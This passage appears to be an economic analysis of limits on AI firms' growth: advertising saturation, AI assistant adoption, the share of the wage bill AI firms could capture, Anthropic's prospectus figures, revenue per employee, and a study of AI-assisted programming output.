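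The number of people left to sign up is a better sign of saturation. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, up from 5.8 billion the year before. More than 1.1 billion of them are in China, which blocks Meta's main apps. About three quarters of the remaining 4.9 billion use a Meta app every day. Meta's user base is therefore growing about as fast as the internet.

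The evidence on hours is more mixed. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* analyzed surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries by the research firm GWI. Time spent on social media had peaked in 2022 and fallen by almost 10 percent by the end of 2024, to 2 hours and 20 minutes a day, with the steepest drop among young people. But people estimate their own screen time badly, and North America, where Meta earns far more per user than elsewhere, did not follow the trend. Meta has also agreed in a legal settlement to limit teenagers' use of its apps, which will somewhat reduce the time spent on them.

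Total advertising spending seems to have a ceiling too. In the United States it has mostly stayed between 1 and 3 percent of gross domestic product since the 1920s. Radio, television and the web each took much of their advertising revenue from older media. Companies spent a little over $1 trillion on advertising worldwide in 2025, and Meta received almost a fifth of it. If Meta's advertising revenue grew by 26 percent a year and total spending by 8 percent, Meta would receive all the world's advertising spending in about eleven years. Its growth will have to slow well before then unless advertising takes a much larger share of the economy than it ever has.

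### More revenue from the same hours

Meta's revenue has still grown by about a quarter a year, largely because AI has improved the choice of both posts and ads. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said that better recommendations had led people to spend 5 percent more time on Facebook and 10 percent more on Threads, its rival to X. Time spent watching video on Instagram had risen by more than 30 percent in a year, though some of that probably replaced time spent on photos.

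The gains in advertising were larger. According to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, Meta credits its AI models with helping to raise clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3 percent and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted) by 15.7 percent. If the conversion gain applied to every ad, advertisers could pay 14 percent more per ad and still pay slightly less per conversion (1.14 / 1.157 = 0.985). Meta measured these gains itself, and some buyers might have bought anyway, but advertisers did pay the higher prices.

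Ad revenue can therefore keep growing for at least some years after user hours stop growing. Ad prices are much further from their limit than hours are. That limit depends on how much profit advertisers make from the sales that ads bring them, and better ad selection moves the price of each ad closer to it.

### The slowdown in late 2026

Google and Amazon had weaker results. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Google's search ad revenue grew 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its slowest pace in five quarters, after 19 percent in the first quarter and 17 percent in the second. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) splits the increase into 8 percent more paid clicks and a 4 percent higher cost per click. Clicks had grown 11 percent over the first nine months of the year, so the slowdown came partly from slower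 growth in clicks. The year-earlier comparison was also harder than in previous quarters, because search growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, from 12 percent in the second.

Amazon's ad revenue grew by 11 percent in the third quarter, the slowest pace since the company began reporting it separately in 2022, and its online stores grew by only 2 percent. Most of the drop in ad growth came from the timing of the Prime Day sale, when advertisers spend heavily, which had moved mostly into the second quarter. Ad revenue grew by 26 percent in that quarter before currency effects, according to Sostav's *Рекламная выручка Amazon выросла на 11%* (2026). Over the two quarters together it rose by about 18 percent, from $33.4 billion to $39.5 billion. Amazon expects growth in the high teens for the fourth quarter, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps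 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). That is a modest slowdown from the 22 percent of a year earlier, which Rijo (2026) gives in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*.

The figure for online stores is even harder to interpret. Amazon's estimate implies that moving Prime Day cost it roughly $7 billion of sales. If half of that would have gone to online stores, their sales would have grown by about 7 percent without the move, from about $67 billion a year earlier. Love and Soper point out that Amazon's results fell short of analysts' estimates even though those estimates already allowed for Prime Day.

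### Whether AI products are eating into the old businesses

Love and Soper argue that AI products are starting to take business from the companies that build them. Their best evidence is Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of search with more than a billion monthly users. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode's growth had held back search revenue because its queries earn less. He listed this factor after currency movements, weaker spending by some Asian retailers and the end of the soccer World Cup, which had raised ad spending in the second quarter.

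Google's revenue can grow even if it earns less per query. Suppose people make 100 ordinary searches that earn 10 cents each, or $10 in total. If they add 20 AI Mode queries that earn 2 cents each, Google earns $10.40, although its average per query falls to under 9 cents. If the 20 AI Mode queries replace 20 ordinary searches, Google earns only $8.40.

Google says most AI Mode queries are additional, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company can check this. Schindler's admission does not settle whether some of these queries replaced ordinary searches. It seems to imply that some did, since purely additional queries would not reduce revenue, but he was explaining why queries were growing faster than revenue, and additional queries that earn little would also produce that gap. Google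 also does not say how it counts queries. If it counts each turn of a conversation as one, longer conversations would raise the total without any new demand.

Any damage AI Mode has done to Google's search revenue so far is small. Search growth fell five percentage points between the second and third quarters, and a Search Engine Journal writer, who runs a company that measures how brands appear in AI answers, estimates that currency explains one or two of them. If AI Mode caused all the rest, it would have cost Google an extra $2.3 billion at most in the third quarter. Google Cloud added more than $15 billion over the year.

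AI Mode's drag on search growth will increase as more people use it, unless Google earns more from each query. In response, Google is expanding AI Mode ads to ten more countries and launching ads in follow-up questions in the United States, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026). Sundar Pichai compares the change to the move from computers to phones. During that move, Google's average price per click fell for several years, but its revenue kept rising. Facebook's growth also slowed before it found room for ads on phones. These precedents favor Google, but a conversational answer has less room for ads than a page of links.

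There is little sign in Amazon's third-quarter results that AI is taking sales away, since Prime Day explains most of the slowdown. The larger threat to all three companies may come from agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks for their users. Someone who asks an agent to buy running shoes might not look at a results page, a product listing or a feed, so the platform would lose the time in which it could have shown ads. Gene Munster, an investor whom Love and Soper quote, expects platforms to take a cut of such purchases instead. Their revenue would then be limited by how much people buy rather than by hours of attention.

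### Whether AI assistants meet the same ceiling

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. It added about 400 million users in the first eight months and about as many in the next eleven. If its user base kept growing by 50 percent every eleven months, ChatGPT would reach everyone online outside China, where OpenAI does not offer it, in a little over three years.

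Google's Gemini app shows a similar pattern. It had more than 650 million monthly users in October 2025 (Google, 2025), 750 million in February 2026, 950 million in July (The Decoder, 2026) and more than 1 billion in October (Rijo, 2026). The app gained about 30 million users a month until February, slightly more until July, and perhaps half as many since then. Gemini's monthly count is not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, because it includes people who open the app only once a month.

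The assistants are therefore heading for the same limit on users as the platforms, though they are further from it. They do not depend on hours in the same way, because many charge a subscription. The limit on users would still matter for an organizational explosion, because an assistant that only talks to people cannot outgrow the economy at today's prices. If all 4.9 billion people online outside China paid $20 a month, which most could not afford, that would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year, or 1 percent of world output.

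### Work that needs no audience

Agents change the sum. The revenue from an agent is roughly

revenue = buyers × tasks per buyer × price per task

When buyers delegate work to AI agents, their hours no longer directly limit the number of tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions has to read twenty answers, but someone who tells an agent to move a company's records to a new database can do something else while it works, including starting several other agents.

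Software's use of AI is already growing much faster than the number of people using AI. Google's customers whose programs connect directly to its models processed 7 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, per minute in October 2025. A year later they processed nearly 32 billion per minute, about 4.6 times as many, while the number of Gemini app users grew about 1.5-fold. Some of that traffic comes from chatbots that other companies build on Google's models, rather than from agents. Traffic can also rise much faster than revenue. Amazon says that the number of tokens on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that the price of a token is falling.

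Attention returns when someone has to check the work. Let a be the minutes needed to assign a task, c the minutes needed to check it, and r the share of tasks that a person checks. In a working day of 480 minutes, one person can handle

480 / (a + rc) tasks.

If assigning a task takes 5 minutes and checking it takes 25, a person who checks everything can handle 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, however fast the agents are. Checking only one task in ten raises the number to 64, and checking none raises it only to 96, because assigning tasks still takes time. Growth beyond that requires agents that find their own tasks or get them from other agents.

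How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often agents fail and how much their mistakes cost. If the reviewer earns $60 an hour, a 25-minute check costs $25. If a missed mistake costs $1,000, the check pays for itself when more than 2.5 percent of tasks contain one, assuming the reviewer always catches it. At $100,000 per mistake, the threshold falls to 0.025 percent. As agents become more reliable, companies could stop reviewing routine work early but would probably keep reviewing contracts, medical decisions and changes to critical software for much longer. A second AI system could do some of that review if it does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

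Agents also do not give people more time to use what the agents make. A studio whose agents produce a thousand games a year competes for the same evenings as every other studio, so its sales face the same limit as Meta's. Agents that keep a manufacturer's accounts or repair its software do not need people's attention, so their sales are limited instead by how much of that work companies need and what they will pay for it.

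## Whether AI firms can sell into the world's wage bill

Companies already pay salaries for most of the work that agents might do. The wage bill, the total paid to workers in a year, is therefore the biggest market an AI firm could try to win.

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, on which companies spent about $1.1 trillion worldwide in 2025, according to the advertising group WPP. Amazon competes for retail spending, which the research firm eMarketer puts at a little over $30 trillion a year, about a fifth of it online. The world's wage bill is about $62 trillion a year, estimated by multiplying world output by labor's share of income. The World Bank puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates that workers received 52.4 percent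 of world income in 2024, including what self-employed people earn from their own labor.

| Market | Yearly size | Relative to world output |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| Retail sales | a little over $30 trillion | 26% |
| Pay to all workers | $62 trillion | 52% |

These markets overlap, since the price of a pair of shoes includes the wages of the people who made them and the cost of advertising them. Retailers also pass most of their revenue on to suppliers. Even so, a firm that won almost a fifth of the world's wage bill, Meta's share of advertising, would take in about $11 trillion a year, fifteen times Amazon's revenue in 2025.

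### Anthropic's $40 trillion

An AI firm without robots cannot lay bricks, drive trucks or bathe patients, so it can compete only for knowledge work, which people do mainly with information. In its stock market prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic said it believed that knowledge workers' labor represented more than $40 trillion in economic value in 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes that the company did not explicitly call this its addressable market (the total yearly spending a product could in principle compete for) but effectively suggested that it was.

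Other companies have measured their markets more narrowly. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains that the data company Snowflake counted its potential customers and multiplied by what each might spend. Airbnb added up spending on short stays, long stays and experiences, most of which went to other businesses, for a total of $3.4 trillion. SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion market earlier in 2026, mostly from projections of the AI market. Anthropic instead counted the value of work that AI might do, including work no one has ever bought from a software company.

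The $40 trillion estimate comes from Anthropic, which sells AI, and outsiders would find it hard to verify. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported $30 trillion. Knowledge work did not grow by a third in two months, so the estimate probably depends a good deal on what Anthropic chose to count. The company also benefits when people expect AI to replace office workers. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* points out that a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about entry-level office jobs also served as a sales pitch to investors.

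Anthropic's $40 trillion figure looks more like a share of world output, which includes the profit employers make on their staff, than a share of pay. Anthropic describes it as economic value, which is broader than pay. If it were all pay, knowledge workers would earn almost two thirds of the world's wage bill, which seems too high because most of the world's workers farm, build, sell goods in person or care for people. Jones and Tonetti put remote work at about a third of the economy, which would be $39 trillion worldwide.

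An employer that replaces a worker with AI saves only the worker's pay, because it already had the profit on that worker's output. If knowledge workers receive 52 percent of the value of their work, the same share that workers receive of world income, their pay comes to about $21 trillion. That is roughly the most that employers could spend on AI without raising their costs, if the AI only does the same work.

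Anthropic also described its near-term aim as making knowledge workers more productive, which is a smaller business than replacing them. Suppose a law firm pays a lawyer $200,000 a year. A tool that makes the lawyer 20 percent more productive is worth up to $40,000 to the firm, while one that does the whole job is worth up to $200,000. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Fortune that Claude's coding arguably replaces people's work from start to finish, so its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The $40 trillion applies at most to AI that does the whole job.

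### Tenfold growth

Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and about twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available* reports a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic calculates the run rate by scaling up 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions to a full year.

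If the run rate kept growing tenfold a year, the number of years it would take to reach a given size is

years = log₁₀(target / $81 billion).

Revenue would reach $1 trillion after log₁₀(12.3), or 1.1, years, in early December 2027, and $40 trillion after 2.7 years, in July 2029. About half a year later, one company's revenue would exceed today's world output.

A firm growing tenfold a year must therefore slow down, or the economy must change a great deal. Faster economic growth would not delay this for long. If AI doubled the value of all knowledge work every year, starting from $40 trillion, the firm would gain on that total by a factor of five each year and catch up with it in 3.9 years instead of 2.7.

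Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Tenfold growth in a year requires revenue to rise 1.78-fold every quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.56 billion, but only 1.5-fold in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The finance professor Aswath Damodaran attributes the slowdown to gains by OpenAI, a shortage of computing capacity and some customers' switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. However, the run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, compared with $6 billion in August and September together.

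Anthropic itself has projected much slower growth. In August it was projecting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to two people who knew its finances (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). That implies growth of about 1.7x a year from the October run rate to the middle of 2028.

| Yearly growth | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $5 trillion | Years to $40 trillion |
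|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4x (the pace from July to October 2026) | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 1.7x (implied by Anthropic's 2028 projection) | 4.7 | 7.8 | 11.7 |

Even the slowest of these rates would be extraordinary for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, since the seven fast-growing companies Epoch AI studied typically grew 1.3x a year on their way to $100 billion.

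### What competition leaves of a wage

A wage is the most an employer would pay for AI that does the same job, but a seller can charge that much only if the employer has no cheaper option. Suppose a company pays a translator $100 for a document, and an AI system that costs its developer $1 to run can translate it equally well. A developer with no rivals could charge almost $100. If a second developer has an equally good system, each can win the customer by undercutting the other, and the price falls toward $1. The company then keeps most of the $99 difference, or passes it on to its own customers if it has rivals too.

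At that price, AI firms earn little more than $1 for every $100 of wages they replace. If they replaced all $21 trillion of knowledge workers' pay at that rate and companies bought no more work than before, the AI industry would take in a few hundred billion dollars a year.

A June commentary in Fortune (2026) estimates that openly available models are cutting the price of running AI by 30 to 50 percent a year, which limits what other developers can charge. If prices fell by 40 percent a year, a developer would have to sell 4.6 times as much after three years to earn the same revenue. But the estimate covers a changing mix of models, and a customer who moves to a better model each year may keep paying about the same per unit of text.

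In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) sets out to value Anthropic after reading its prospectus. He splits the AI market into cheap models, whose sellers might earn operating margins of about 10 percent, and the most capable models, which might earn close to 40 percent. He expects three quarters of Anthropic's revenue to come from the second group. Even at a 40 percent margin, a firm charges only $1.67 for something that costs $1 to provide, so the customer in the translation example would still pay less than 2 percent of the old wage.

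In a 2004 study of American businesses from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus compared gains in productivity with the extra profits that followed. He found that innovators captured about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, and that buyers received nearly all the rest through lower prices.

Applying his result to AI gives a very rough estimate. If AI did $40 trillion worth of work for almost nothing, so that nearly all of it counted as newly created value, 2 percent would be $800 billion a year in profit. At the 32.5 percent margin that Damodaran's split implies, that would mean revenue of about $2.5 trillion for all AI developers together.

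Nordhaus's 2 percent is an average over a whole economy, and some innovators, such as Nvidia, keep far more of the value they create. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, so prices may stay above cost for longer than they did for a typical invention. But some AI developers now give away close substitutes for their rivals' models, which happened with few of the innovations Nordhaus studied.

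### How much more work companies would buy

Companies also buy more work when it gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is ε and the price falls to a tenth, purchases rise by a factor of 10^ε and total spending changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1).

| Elasticity (ε) | Work bought after the price falls to a tenth | Total spending |
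|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% of the old amount |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times the old amount |

Different kinds of work would fall in different rows. A company files one tax return a year however cheap accountants become, so spending on tax returns would probably shrink. Software is more likely to be in the bottom row, because many companies want programs they cannot afford to commission.

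The bottom row cannot describe all knowledge work. If companies spent 3.2 times $40 trillion on it, the total would be about $126 trillion, more than today's world output. Buyers' incomes would have to grow by a similar amount, and those incomes also depend on physical goods and services. High elasticities are therefore most plausible for a single field, where spending can move in from elsewhere. This could help an AI firm grow quickly in its early years, but much less once it sold to most of the economy.

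### Workers are also customers

Someone who loses a salary to an AI system also stops spending it. Suppose employers replace workers who earned $10 trillion a year with AI that costs $2 trillion. The other $8 trillion goes into either lower prices or profits. Lower prices leave other people with more money to spend on new products. Higher profits go to shareholders, who tend to save more of their income than workers do. If the whole $8 trillion went to profits, and shareholders spent 50 cents of each dollar where the displaced workers had spent 90, total consumption would fall by $3.2 trillion, or 2.7 percent of world output.

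Investment could make up for the spending lost when workers are displaced, as spending on data centers is doing for now. But companies build data centers because they expect someone to buy what the machines produce, so investment cannot replace lost consumption indefinitely. Governments could tax AI firms' profits and pay the displaced workers, and the workers could find other jobs at lower pay. How much demand falls would depend mostly on how quickly those payments and jobs arrive.

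This effect would hardly constrain an AI firm while it is small. A software company that lays off a hundred programmers loses almost no customers, because its customers work elsewhere. The programmers' cuts in spending are spread among sellers across the economy, so this would begin to affect an AI firm only after it or its competitors had replaced a large part of the workforce.

### How many firms use AI

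The US Census Bureau surveys American firms every two weeks about their use of AI. About 18 percent reported using it in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, an increase of half a percentage point a month. If that pace continued, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031.

The survey counts the firms that use AI, not how much work AI does or how much firms spend on it. A bakery that uses a chatbot to draft a flyer counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Large firms employ many more people and are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employers use it is higher than 22 percent. But the share of work that AI does is probably much lower, because most firms that use it still rely on people for nearly everything.

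Anthropic's sales have grown mainly because existing customers are spending more. The company told investors that its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about thirteen times the previous year's, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If the spending figure covers most of its customers, roughly 70 percent of its latest revenue came from customers it already had. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950, and around 250 spent at least $10 million. Five customers supply a quarter of its revenue.

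Growth of this kind reaches the limit set by the wage bill sooner than the Census figures suggest. If a company with a wage bill of $1 billion spends $1 million a year on AI and that spending rises ninefold every year, it reaches $9 million, then $81 million, then $729 million, almost three quarters of the original wage bill. A fourth year of ninefold growth would be impossible unless the company itself grew enormously. Further growth for its AI suppliers would then have to come from firms that had not yet adopted AI, and firms are adopting it slowly.

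Anthropic's economists set out three possible futures for the American economy, according to Nolan (2026). In one, AI has an effect similar to the internet's, and the gains arrive gradually. In another, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but adoption lags behind what it can do. Anthropic's revenue in that case would depend heavily on how long the lag lasted.

### How far the ceiling rises

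Each of these steps reduces the $40 trillion. The table estimates one firm's revenue after these reductions, assuming that AI can do half of knowledge work, that its price falls to a tenth of the wage, and that the leading developer wins a fifth of the spending, about Meta's share of advertising. These assumptions don't strongly favor either side.

| Step | If ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of knowledge work, by Anthropic's estimate | $40 trillion | $40 trillion |
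| Pay of knowledge workers (52 percent) | $21 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Pay for the half that AI can do | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion |
| Spending after the price falls to a tenth | $3.3 trillion | $10.5 trillion |
| Revenue of one firm with a fifth of the market | $0.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Relative to world output | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The first result is about the size of Amazon and the second is three times as large. The firm would be bigger than any platform so far but nowhere near outgrowing the economy. Other estimates fall in the same range. Damodaran thinks the market for AI could eventually be worth $5 trillion or more, and his main case has Anthropic's revenue approaching $1 trillion by 2036, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?* (2026). He is far from certain, and his valuations of the company range from below zero to $4.04 trillion.

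The result depends most on the price. If one firm had no serious rivals and could charge close to the full wage, it would take in $10.5 trillion for half of knowledge work and $21 trillion for all of it, 18 percent of today's world output. Unless AI makes the economy much larger, $21 trillion is the upper limit for a firm that sells only knowledge work. To exceed it, the firm would need robots that do physical work, or it would have to sell finished products instead of labor.

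Anthropic has shown some interest in selling products. According to NDTV Profit, Damodaran highlights its ambition to enter businesses that its own agents could disrupt, including pharmaceuticals. When an AI developer rents research agents to a drug company, competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing. If the developer discovers the drug itself, a patent keeps rivals from copying it for years, and the developer can charge what patients and insurers will pay. But it would also have to run clinical trials, win regulatory approval, build or hire factories, and compete with some of its own customers.

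## Whether output can grow without more employees

A firm that captured a large share of the world's spending on wages by hiring people to do the work, as a staffing agency does, could grow only as fast as it recruited. An AI firm could grow faster only if its output rose much faster than its staff. The usual measure of output relative to staff is revenue per employee, a year's revenue divided by the number of employees.

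The table below covers 2025, except that Nvidia's year ended in January 2026 and Anthropic's in September 2026. The four platforms' headcounts come from their annual reports. Anthropic's revenue per employee comes from its prospectus, as reported by Mint. OpenAI's numbers come from press reports, and its headcount dates from March 2026.

| | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
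| Google | $402.8 billion | 191,000 | $2.1 million |
| Amazon | $716.9 billion | 1.58 million | $0.45 million |
| Meta | $201.0 billion | 79,000 | $2.5 million |
| Nvidia | $215.9 billion | 42,000 | $5.1 million |
| OpenAI | about $13 billion | about 4,500 | about $2.9 million |
| Anthropic | about $35.3 billion | about 5,300 | $6.6 million |

Anthropic's headcount in the table is its revenue over the twelve months divided by $6.6 million per employee. The same calculation for the year before, at $1.4 million per employee, gives about 1,900 people, so Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold while its staff not quite tripled. AI developers rarely publish staff numbers, so estimates like this are common. Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming each company has kept hiring at its recent pace.

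### What the ratio leaves out

Revenue per employee counts only people on the company's own payroll. In March 2019 Google had about 102,000 employees and 121,000 temporary workers and contractors, according to an internal document that the *New York Times* saw. Google's 2018 revenue was $1.3 million per employee, but $0.6 million per person if the count includes temporary workers and contractors. Amazon's headcount likewise leaves out the hundreds of thousands of drivers who work for contractors and deliver its parcels.

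Outsourced manufacturing has a similar effect. TSMC's employees make Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia's revenue includes the full price of each chip. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue was about $5.1 million per employee, or about $3.7 million (71 percent) after subtracting the cost of making its products. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so the people who build and run the data centers it uses mostly work for other companies too.

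Some of a company's revenue also goes straight to its partners. In 2024 Google paid $54.9 billion to partner sites, browser makers and phone makers that sent it traffic. Subtracting those payments lowers its revenue per employee for the year from $1.9 million to $1.6 million. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* raises the same issue about Anthropic, which books sales at the full price while some competitors book only what they keep. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would book $100 under the first method and $80 under the second. Even with 20% taken off every sale, Anthropic's revenue would still be about $5.3 million per employee.

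### Google at the same size

According to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, Google had about 32,000 employees when it crossed $30 billion in revenue, and Anthropic had roughly 5,000 when it did.

The employee count for Anthropic is about right, but the one for Google is too high. Google had 32,467 employees at the end of 2011, when its revenue for the year was $37.9 billion. Its twelve-month revenue had already passed $30 billion in the first quarter of 2011, when it had about 26,000 employees. Anthropic's passed $30 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it had a little over 5,000, so Google had about five times as many employees when it reached that level.

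Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap further. Google's 2008 revenue of $21.8 billion is worth roughly $33 billion in 2026 dollars, and the company had about 20,000 employees that year. By that comparison, Anthropic needed about a quarter as many people as Google rather than a sixth.

Mentat also puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $9.4 million, but that figure is based on its May 2026 run rate, while the Apple and Google figures beside it are based on yearly revenue.

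High revenue per employee does not show that AI does the work, because a surge in demand can also raise it. Nvidia's revenue per employee rose from $1.0 million in fiscal 2023 to $3.6 million in fiscal 2025, during the rush to buy AI chips. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million during a similar surge. AI developers have also hired quickly throughout. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic's staff has since grown about eighteenfold.

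### Why the platforms kept hiring

Software let companies add users without adding staff in proportion. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users and 55 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it, as Newman notes in *Hyperproductivity* (2025). But the large platforms went on to hire many thousands of people.

| | Period | Growth in revenue | Growth in staff | Revenue per employee |
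|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2004 to 2025 | 126-fold | 63-fold | $1.1 million to $2.1 million |
| Amazon | 2005 to 2025 | 84-fold | 131-fold | $0.71 million to $0.45 million |
| Meta | 2012 to 2025 | 39-fold | 17-fold | $1.1 million to $2.5 million |
| Nvidia | fiscal 2016 to 2026 | 43-fold | 4.6-fold | $0.54 million to $5.1 million |

Google's revenue per employee grew by less than a fifth between 2004 and 2025 after adjusting for inflation, as American prices rose by about 70 percent. Facebook had 229,000 monthly users per employee at the end of 2012 and about 40,000 at the end of 2021, although by then many of its staff worked on other products.

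Much of the hiring was for work that software could not do. At the end of 2015 Google had 61,814 employees, of whom 19,082 worked in sales and marketing and 23,336 in research and development. Small advertisers buy through a website, but large ones want a person to help plan campaigns and settle problems. Facebook also had to judge posts that users reported. It said in 2021 that 40,000 people, including contractors, worked on safety and security, up from about 10,000 in 2017. Amazon's staff grew from 798,000 at the end of 2019 to 1.6 million at the end of 2021, mostly to pack and move extra orders during the pandemic.

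Many of the other new employees worked on new products. Google told investors in 2018 and 2019 that its cloud business was adding the most people, in both engineering and sales. Meta hired thousands to work on virtual reality.

A firm that hires may not need the extra people to grow. Suppose a company has revenue of $2 million per employee, and a new salesperson would cost $300,000 and add $400,000 of profit before pay. The company gains $100,000 by hiring, although its revenue per employee may fall. The platforms had so much profit to invest that many such jobs were worth filling, so their headcounts overstate the staff that their main businesses required.

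### Layoffs and layers of management

Meta's revenue kept growing after it cut its staff. The company had grown from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 87,000 in September 2022. It laid off 11,000 people that November and announced 10,000 more cuts in March 2023. By the end of 2023 it had 67,000 employees, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier. Revenue rose by 16 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2024. The existing business evidently did not depend on the people who left, but some of them had been working on products for later years, so the cuts may have done harm that does not appear in revenue for those two years.

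In March 2023, Zuckerberg argued that a project that looks worthwhile because it earns more than its direct cost also requires coordination, since it needs a leader from another team and support from recruiters and other departments. He planned to remove several layers of management, turn many managers back into individual contributors and give most of the remaining managers up to ten direct reports.

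In a company of 86,000 where each manager oversees seven people, about 12,000 employees are managers and about six layers separate the top from the bottom. With ten people per manager, the company needs 8,600 managers and five layers. That saves several thousand salaries, but a decision still has to pass through almost as many people. Doubling the staff adds only a fraction of a layer, so the number of layers alone cannot explain why large companies slow down. The number of teams that must agree probably matters more.

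Google and Amazon made similar cuts. Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023 and by August 2025 had removed more than a third of the managers who led small teams. Amazon announced 14,000 office layoffs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the first round to excess layers of management and to culture rather than to AI.

Having more employees did not let Google draw people away from Facebook either, because their friends were already there. When Google launched its social network Google+ in 2011, it had about ten times as many employees as Facebook. Its chief executive, Larry Page, reportedly tied a quarter of every employee's bonus to the success of its social products. Google had already launched Orkut, which became popular in Brazil and India but not in the United States, and Buzz, which it closed after less than two years. By 2018,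 90 percent of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds.

Copying AI workers might remove the need for layers of managers, but a million copied engineers would have had the same trouble as Google's human engineers in getting people's friends to move to Google+.

### Scale without mass

Economists noticed before the AI boom that some firms could grow without adding staff at the same rate. In the 2008 paper *Scale Without Mass*, Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues argued that software lets a company copy an improved way of working to all its sites at once. Brynjolfsson and his coauthor Andrew McAfee gave the example of the pharmacy chain CVS, which found that it was checking customers' insurance too late, after they had left the counter. CVS moved the check earlier, built the new procedure into its software, and had it running in about 4,000 pharmacies within a year.

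One study found that sales had become more concentrated since the mid-1990s in American industries that relied heavily on information technology. In those industries, the gaps between strong and weak firms had also widened, and companies had changed rank more often. The more frequent changes in rank count against an organizational explosion, because a leader that could copy its improvements everywhere was also more likely to be overtaken by a rival that copied a better one. Copying an improvement also didn't always remove the need for employees, as CVS still needed pharmacists in every shop to follow a rule it had copied.

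In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and four colleagues used American census data to study six large sectors from 1982 to 2012. The biggest firms' share of sales rose in all six, generally by more than their share of employment. Labor's share of income fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, mainly because business moved to firms that already spent little of their income on pay.

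Suppose ordinary firms pay out 60 percent of their value added in wages, and superstar firms pay out 30 percent. If the superstars' part of the economy grows from 20 to 50 percent, labor's share falls from 54 to 45 percent without any firm changing how it works. An economy could therefore rely less on labor even while companies such as Google kept hiring. But over three decades, this shift toward superstar firms moved labor's share by only a few points in most sectors, and none of the superstars came close to operating without employees.

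### What happened when programmers used AI

AI can now write code, which removes one of the remaining links between a platform's output and its staff.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

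In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used the tools and then kept rising with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is clearly different from zero.

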